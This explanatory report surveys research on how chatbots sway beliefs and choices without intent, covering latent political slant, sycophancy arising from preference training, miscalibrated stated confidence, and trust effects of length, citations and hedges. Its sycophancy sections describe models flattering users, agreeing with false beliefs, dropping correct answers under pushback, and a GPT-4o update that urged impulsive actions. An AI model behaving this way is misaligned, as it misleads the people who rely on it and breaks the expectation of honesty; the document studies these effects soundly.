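# How chatbots influence votes, purchases and financial decisions without intending to

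## What influence without intent means and how it is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that its developer trains on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trains further to answer questions. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about history, politics, products and money, and the answers can change what they believe or choose. Influence without intent is such a change when it results from an ordinary answer and nobody intended it or instructed the chatbot to cause it.

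Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The summary she gets contains nothing false, but it leaves her with a slightly better opinion of strikes than an encyclopedia entry would have. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events: the Seattle strike, and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's version. Another read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been told to write as a "historian and teacher" but given no political direction. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries deliberately framed as liberal or conservative. Participants then answered questions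 on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers. This difference was small but statistically significant, and about half the shift that the deliberately liberal summaries produced. The facts in the ordinary summaries were accurate, but the selection and framing of those facts gave the summaries a latent slant.

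When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the ordinary summaries in any group. The groups may have been too small to reveal a small effect, but a further statistical check gave moderate support to there being no effect in them, which is hard to square with the overall finding. The experiment also lacked a neutral baseline. It shows that people who read GPT-4o's summaries ended up slightly to the left of those who read Wikipedia, but it cannot show which source left readers closer to neutral. A press release on the study, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, includes the remark that such effects are modest but could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it recorded opinions straight after reading.

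### Persuasion, manipulation, trust, reliance and calibration

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as the broad term for any influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The term covers both a doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug and a salesman who falsely claims that an offer ends tonight.

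The salesman is also manipulating. Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues consider AI output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does, if it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, but concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

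Accurate information can still manipulate or harm people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a person who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real, recent crashes. An honest and well-reasoned argument can also do harm if it leaves something out. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who accepts good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. They call damage to a person's reasoning a process harm and damage from what the person then does an outcome harm, so the harm to the child is an outcome harm without a process harm.

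Trust is a person's belief that a source is accurate and well-meaning. Researchers usually measure it with survey questions, for instance by asking users to rate from 1 to 7 how far they believe a chatbot's answers about mortgages. Some definitions are closer to action, such as "willingness to depend", a phrase El-Sayed and colleagues borrow. Reliance is the action itself, such as taking the mortgage the chatbot suggested. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. Someone in a hurry may rate a chatbot as unreliable and follow its advice anyway because checking would take an hour.

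Calibration is how closely a chatbot's confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot expresses 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident, and a user who trusts its stated confidence will rely on it too much.

### Three situations that look alike to the user

In instructed persuasion, an operator or experimenter tells the chatbot to change the user's mind, for example to win support for a candidate. Most of the well-known experiments on AI and political opinion are of this type, and they show what chatbots can do when told to persuade.

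An operator can also slant a chatbot without telling the people who use it. Shu and colleagues mention xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims. A milder slant might not be so easy to see. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) examines writing assistance from models with a built-in opinion and calls the resulting shift in users' own opinions "latent persuasion".

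A chatbot's default answer, such as the strike summary, is what it says when nobody has told it to favour a side or a product. People still chose the training text and rewarded some answers over others, and those choices can leave a lean that no one planned. A user who reads one paragraph about a strike cannot tell an operator's hidden slant from an accident of training. The difference matters for fixing the problem, since an operator can withdraw an instruction, while a lean from training may be difficult to find and remove. It also matters for measurement, because an experiment with a chatbot instructed to persuade is weak evidence of how far an ordinary answer moves people.

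### Does manipulation require intent?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can manipulate without meaning to, and whether a chatbot's default answer can ever be manipulative depends on who is right. In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, for example by inducing a false belief or undeserved guilt. On his account, the manipulator influences the other person intentionally. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards Noggle's account as the most significant of its kind.

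The best argument for requiring intent is that without it almost any influence would count as manipulation. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and even one who gives both must give one first, which may sway the patient. A chatbot that summarises a strike must also put some fact first. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in 2026), Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares such unavoidable influence to passengers bumping into each other in a crowded subway car. Jones, on the way to a job interview, uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Noggle argues that the inevitable bumping does not excuse Jones. The example also supports requiring intent, because what Jones did does not make the ordinary jostling an assault.

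Carroll and colleagues give an example involving an AI system that is still learning. The system may try actions more or less at random, and one of these may happen to be covert, harmful and of a kind that its training would reward. A definition that counts this single accident as manipulation seems too lax. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also want to keep intent as a criterion because it separates systems that manipulate incidentally from those that do so purposefully.

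Some philosophers argue that people can manipulate others without intending to. Marcia Baron holds that manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* goes further and defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, a cafeteria manager might put salad at eye level to get students to eat it, without wanting them to reason badly or caring whether they reason at all. On Klenk's account, this lack of care is what makes influence manipulative, so manipulation can be unintentional.

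This argument is stronger for software. Noggle's entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones sell more of a product or win more votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a human designer had picked them, and the lack of intent would leave users no better off. Intent is also hard to test for. Carroll and colleagues treat an AI system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Testing for this tends to require knowing what the system foresees and values, which researchers cannot readily extract from a language model.

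One intermediate position is to call only intentional acts manipulation and the rest "manipulation-like". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) instead suggests imputing intent from the designers, the product or the user, or replacing intent with foreseeable harm, as negligence law does. Carroll and colleagues note that legal systems already differ in finance, where market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

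El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect, regardless of intent. That seems the better choice for chatbots, since a researcher can test how an answer affects its readers but has no reliable test of the model's intent. The surgeon's problem remains, however. Without intent, the definition has to distinguish manipulation from other influence by whether the output degrades a person's decision-making, and it is not obvious that a slightly liberal summary of a strike does so. A sufficiently selective summary might, since El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion. Much influence without intent may not be manipulation, but it can still matter if it reaches enough people.

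### How researchers measure an effect

Someone who discusses taxes with a chatbot and later favours a tax cut may have leaned that way from the start, and perhaps raised the subject for that reason. Researchers can account for this by randomly assigning who gets the chatbot's answer. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the answer.

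What an experiment measures depends on its comparison group. Comparing chatbot users with people who read nothing measures the whole effect of getting information, while comparing them with people who read Wikipedia measures the chatbot's effect beyond that of another source. If the control group instead talks with the chatbot about something unrelated, the comparison excludes any effect of merely having chatted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group one-sided information cards, so its comparison isolates what a conversation adds to slanted text.

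Many experiments also ask people for their opinions before and after they use the chatbot. Comparing each person's two answers makes small changes easier to detect. However, people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to stay consistent, or may guess what the study is about.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers normally spread. The result is an SD effect, also known as Cohen's *d*:

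*d* = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ SD

Shu and colleagues report *d* = 0.14 for the 0.1-point gap in opinion between readers of the GPT-4o summaries and readers of Wikipedia, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of the GPT-4o summaries was at about the 56th percentile of the Wikipedia readers.

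Percentage points measure changes in the share of people who do something. If the share who vote yes rises from 50% to 53%, it has risen by three percentage points. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people whom the treatment never reached. If a campaign sends a link to a thousand people and six hundred ignore it, the average still includes all thousand.

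An invented example shows how the units relate. Voters rate their support for a ballot measure from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation (SD) of 25. Those who read a chatbot's summary average 52, and the control group averages 50. The effect is 2 points, or 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 votes yes, the yes share is 50% in the control group and 53.2% among the readers, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. If only 40% of the people offered the summary open it, and it has no effect on the others, the gain across everyone offered it is 0.4 × 3.2, or about 1.3 percentage points.

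| Unit | Effect on those who read the summary | Intent-to-treat effect, if 40% read it |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 scale | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviations | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Percentage points of the vote | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The last row depends on how close the contest is. If average support had started at 75, fewer people would be near the point where their vote would change, and the same 2-point shift would move only about 1.9 percentage points of the vote among readers. The estimate also rests on the optimistic assumption that people vote the way they tell a survey they will.

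The political effects of chatbots are usually compared with those of advertising. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of advertising's effect on vote choice as less than one percentage point. It compares this with experiments in which chatbots instructed to promote a candidate raised support by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a point on a rating scale is not a percentage point of the vote. The experiments also ensured that participants had the conversation, whereas people outside the laboratory choose whether to have it and hear many competing messages.

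### From an answer to a decision

For a chatbot's default answer to change a vote or a purchase, it has to lean toward one option, and a person has to see it, trust it and act on it. Weakness at any step reduces the final effect. Even a slight slant might have a considerable effect if millions of people request the answer, whereas a strongly slanted answer that nobody requests has none. People sometimes act on an answer without trusting it, as the hurried mortgage customer does.

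Researchers call the second of these steps exposure, which is limited by the number of people who use chatbots. About half of US adults use them, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), although the wording of the question changed between the two surveys. In the same survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026, 13% said they use chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026).

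Worldwide figures come mostly from the companies. OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion by early December. The number of separate people is probably lower, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

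## Why chatbots write fluent, agreeable and slanted answers

Default answers usually read well, often agree with the user and sometimes lean toward one side. Training can produce all three traits without the developer intending them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of training. The developer starts with a base model, an LLM that has only learned to predict text, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the developer has the model answer many prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the model to make the kind that rated well more likely.

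### Fluency comes from prediction

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that came next in the text. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model writes grammatical, well-organised prose, because most of the text it learned from was like that. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Accurate statements about famous events, such as the moon landing, are so common that the model usually reproduces them. But if someone asks when a small town's library opened, the training text may hardly mention it. A year is still the most likely continuation of "The library opened in", so the model may supply a wrong one in equally assured prose.

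Learning to predict text also makes models somewhat inclined to agree with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. It compared the probability of each option with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted toward the suggested option, and a professor's suggestion had more effect than that of a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. Just mentioning that B was one of the options also made B more likely. Raters' preferences cannot explain these shifts, because base models have had no feedback from raters.

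### How a small preference becomes a habit

In preference training, raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score, *r*. The standard formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, relates the scores to the raters' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

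If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If answer a scores 0.4 more than answer b, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67 and the probability is 1 ÷ 1.67, or about 60%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so if raters chose a over b 60% of the time, a's score ends up about 0.4 above b's. The choices don't include the raters' reasons, so if raters liked an answer for its length or confident tone, those qualities can raise the score too.

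The chatbot can end up far more one-sided than the raters were. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In it, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

Here β stands for how hard training pushes toward high scores, and ∝ means the results need rescaling to add up to 100%. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees scores 0.4 more than every answer that corrects the user. The table shows how often the model would agree after training.

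| Strength of training (β) | If it agreed 50% of the time before | If it agreed 1% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 36% |

The same arithmetic applies to long or confident answers. It also shows why knowledge helps, since a model that rarely makes an error to begin with has fewer errors to amplify.

Real reward models favour agreement with the user on some prompts but not on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

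### What raters reward

Researchers have checked whether the raters prefer sycophantic answers, which agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the features of 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also tended to favor truthful answers.

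Training can also make chatbots' answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reported that reward models' scores correlated very strongly with length, and that it was hard to raise the scores through reinforcement learning without making answers longer. Some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more information.

To separate style from substance, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). Training data may explain the difference. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs, reward models trained on such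 data disagreed with the majority of raters about jargon more than half the time. A chatbot's padding and jargon may therefore come from a reward model that exaggerated a weak pattern in its training data, and people may not like the result.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preference data. The more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable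 answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

These results weaken, but don't rule out, the simple explanation that people like flattery and chatbots learn to supply it. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, close to the 60% in the worked example, and strong training could amplify that preference. Much depends on whether the reward model learns to favour agreement in general or only when the user is right.

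### Agreement without raters

Fine-tuning on example answers can have the same effect as ratings. After models answered a question correctly, Yao and colleagues replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, but every fine-tuned version that the researchers could compare with its base model gave up correct answers more often. In one family of models, the problem was worst right after fine-tuning on examples, and preference training then reduced it. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

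Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations after rewriting the chatbot's replies to be warmer without changing their content. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Three of the models were also trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies. They did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, probably caused the increase in errors.

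Many developers now use LLMs instead of some human raters to judge answers, and the grading instructions can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with such criteria, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training with criteria that stressed the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce one.

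In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used, and unintentionally made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

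Sycophancy now varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, with messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a developer can evidently get it close to zero, at least on this test. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini and 7 on average. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how models respond to pressure, not how often real users encounter sycophancy.

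### Does stated confidence track correctness?

A chatbot's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 4, to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one 50% of the time, counting ties as half. For ratings from 0 to 100, the actual figure was 51% to 68%, depending on the model and the test. It was higher, at 62% to 80%, for the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options, which users normally don't see.

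The ratings can also be badly calibrated. On one difficult test, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, although all four models got fewer than half of the questions right.

Kumaran then showed each model its own answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness in nearly every test. The pattern also held for four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A chatbot's stated confidence of 95% is therefore better evidence that it will choose to give its answer than that the answer is right.

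Training after the base stage may worsen overconfidence. Yao and colleagues found that this training made models much more confident in their answers but changed accuracy on most tests by only a few points. The released models gave their chosen option a median probability of 89% to 100%, well above the share of questions they answered correctly.

### Measuring political slant

Many studies, including David Rozado's *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), measure slant by giving chatbots political questionnaires. A common one is the Political Compass Test, which scores answers on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), studies have consistently found that most leading models are left of centre.

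However, people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and models often express different views when they can write freely. A score near the centre also may not reflect moderate views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) hypothesises that the smallest models often score there because their answers depend only weakly on the content of the questions.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, used realistic writing requests instead. They took 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from records of real conversations. They combined each template with a neutral, positive and negative wording of each issue, which gave 2.49 million prompts. In November 2024 they tested eight models on a subset of these, and another LLM classified each response as for, against or neutral.

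When the 212 issues were worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses on 180 of them. It took a side on 111 of these and was neutral on the other 69. One-sidedness is welcome on some issues, such as racism and domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

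Röttger and colleagues compared the models on 20 issues with American voters who answered questions on the website iSideWith. All the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but three issues. They were well to the left of both on the death penalty, which they consistently opposed while Democrats were almost evenly split. The voters were volunteers and the 20 issues may not be typical, so the result is better evidence of the slant's direction than of its size.

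The study could not determine the cause. Models may support same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, without intending to favour a party. Röttger and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues, which found that models trained to be truthful tended to lean left. Where a model was developed may also matter, since Qwen, from China, wrote more favourably about China's political system than the other models did.

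### Slanted compared with what?

Answers that are closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' show bias only if neutrality lies somewhere between the two parties. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that no one has shown that either the zero point of a political test or the average of public opinion is neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a chatbot cannot avoid taking positions, even by staying silent. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that, before chatbots, the philosopher John Rawls thought it impossible for institutions to be neutral in their effects, though Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

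Newer methods use different baselines. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) places an answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing text and a right-wing one. The midpoint depends on those texts, so a more extreme right-wing text would make the same answer look further left. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measures how much emphasis a model gives to each argument on an issue, and cautions that uneven emphasis does not show that the model's lean is wrong.

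This objection rules out any claim about how far a chatbot is from neutral, but a chatbot's answers can still be compared with other sources, as Shu and colleagues did with GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's. A comparison is often enough for studying influence, because what matters is how the answer differs from what the person would otherwise have read.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* judges neutrality by whether people on opposing sides of an issue approve of the same answer, which avoids having to find a midpoint. A refusal can fail this test even if it favours nobody, since it may satisfy neither side. Approval is also an imperfect guide, because an accurate answer about a disputed fact may please only the side that was right.

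## How confidence, length, citations and tone affect trust

People who ask a chatbot a question often can't tell whether the answer is right, so they judge it partly by how it reads. The ease with which people take in information, which psychologists call processing fluency, affects what they believe. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones.

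Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students' belief in them grew, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Judging claims by how familiar they sound and how clearly they are written used to work fairly well. People hear that Paris is the capital of France far more often than they hear any particular mistake about it, so familiarity is some evidence of truth. Clear writing took time and usually some knowledge of the subject. Chatbots weaken the link between clear writing and knowledge, because their wrong answers can read as well as their right ones and they can write a polished paragraph for someone who knows little about the topic.

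*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI evens out differences in how confident writers seem. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their opinions. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might have been involved. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure (at the 10th percentile) seemed 18.3 points more confident on a 100-point scale with AI help, while those who already sounded confident (at the 90th percentile) gained only 2.6 points. Readers can therefore infer less about a writer from a confident tone than they used to.

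### Length and the calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a chatbot's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants, most without specialist knowledge, read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants didn't see.

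To measure how far confidence was from accuracy, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a reader is 90% confident in half of a chatbot's answers, and 60% of those are right. The reader is 50% confident in the other half, and 40% of those are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

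The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's. For GPT-3.5, the readers' error was 0.264 and the model's was 0.104, so the gap was 0.160. It was 0.137 for PaLM 2 and only 0.024 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o tended to be underconfident while its readers were more often overconfident. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each from GPT-3.5, the average reader would be more confident in the right one about 59% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's internal confidence and 50% for a coin toss.

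The researchers' choice of questions probably exaggerated the readers' overconfidence. They included an unusual number of hard questions to cover the full range of the model's confidence. GPT-4o answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so readers who expected it to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident.

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Readers had the most confidence in the long explanations and the least in the bare statements. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers would have ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54%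 of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

A longer explanation can justify confidence if the reader can check its steps. Most of these readers could not, so they seem to have treated length itself as evidence. Training can make chatbots' answers longer, as the previous section described. Chatbot users usually see only one version of an answer, so they may miss padding that they might notice if they compared two.

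### Citations that few people check

Many chatbots now link to sources. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in GPT-4's short answers from 1 to 10. Each person was randomly assigned to get answers with no citations, one or five. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation raised trust by about 0.16 SD, and the other four made no significant difference.

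Some participants unknowingly received random citations taken from other people's questions, so someone who asked about the moon might have got a link about mortgages. After accounting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Participants therefore trusted an answer with random citations about 0.13 points more than one with none.

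Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but a gain of 0.13 points is weak evidence for this. Their analysis also treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten and some people rate more generously than others. This makes all the results look more certain than they are. The experiment better supports the modest claim that people find an answer slightly more credible when it includes a relevant link, which is reasonable if the link supports the answer.

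Participants checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, by moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Discovering an irrelevant link did not noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's next answers.

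People may also think they check sources more than they do. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on medical questions in which participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

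Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than answers to other questions. They suggest that people often phrase political questions in line with their beliefs, and so get answers they find agreeable. The participants chose their own questions, so this difference could have other causes.

### Hedges, percentages and confident wording

Kim and colleagues tested whether people rely less on a chatbot that admits uncertainty. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most could not answer unaided. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of its answers were wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear,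 but...").

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with the group that saw no hedges. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this does not show that the word "I" matters. People who saw impersonal hedges also agreed with hedged answers less often (70.9%) than with unhedged ones (84.7%).

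The results also illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the system and lowered their desire to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but barely changed how competent and well-meaning people thought it was (3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with them).

How certain an answer sounds can greatly affect whether people rely on it when they have little else to go on. In the simulated trivia task of *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These figures are rough, because the percentages for individual phrases are all multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 judgements. But the difference between doubt and certainty is too large to be due to chance.

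Hedges are most useful on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this reduced readers' calibration error from 0.264 to 0.150, which narrowed the calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error was 0.203, still an improvement.

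Readers also interpret hedges differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to express. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Japanese speakers read the most confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence in the most doubtful ones. Each language had only 7 to 10 raters, so some of these differences may come from the individual raters.

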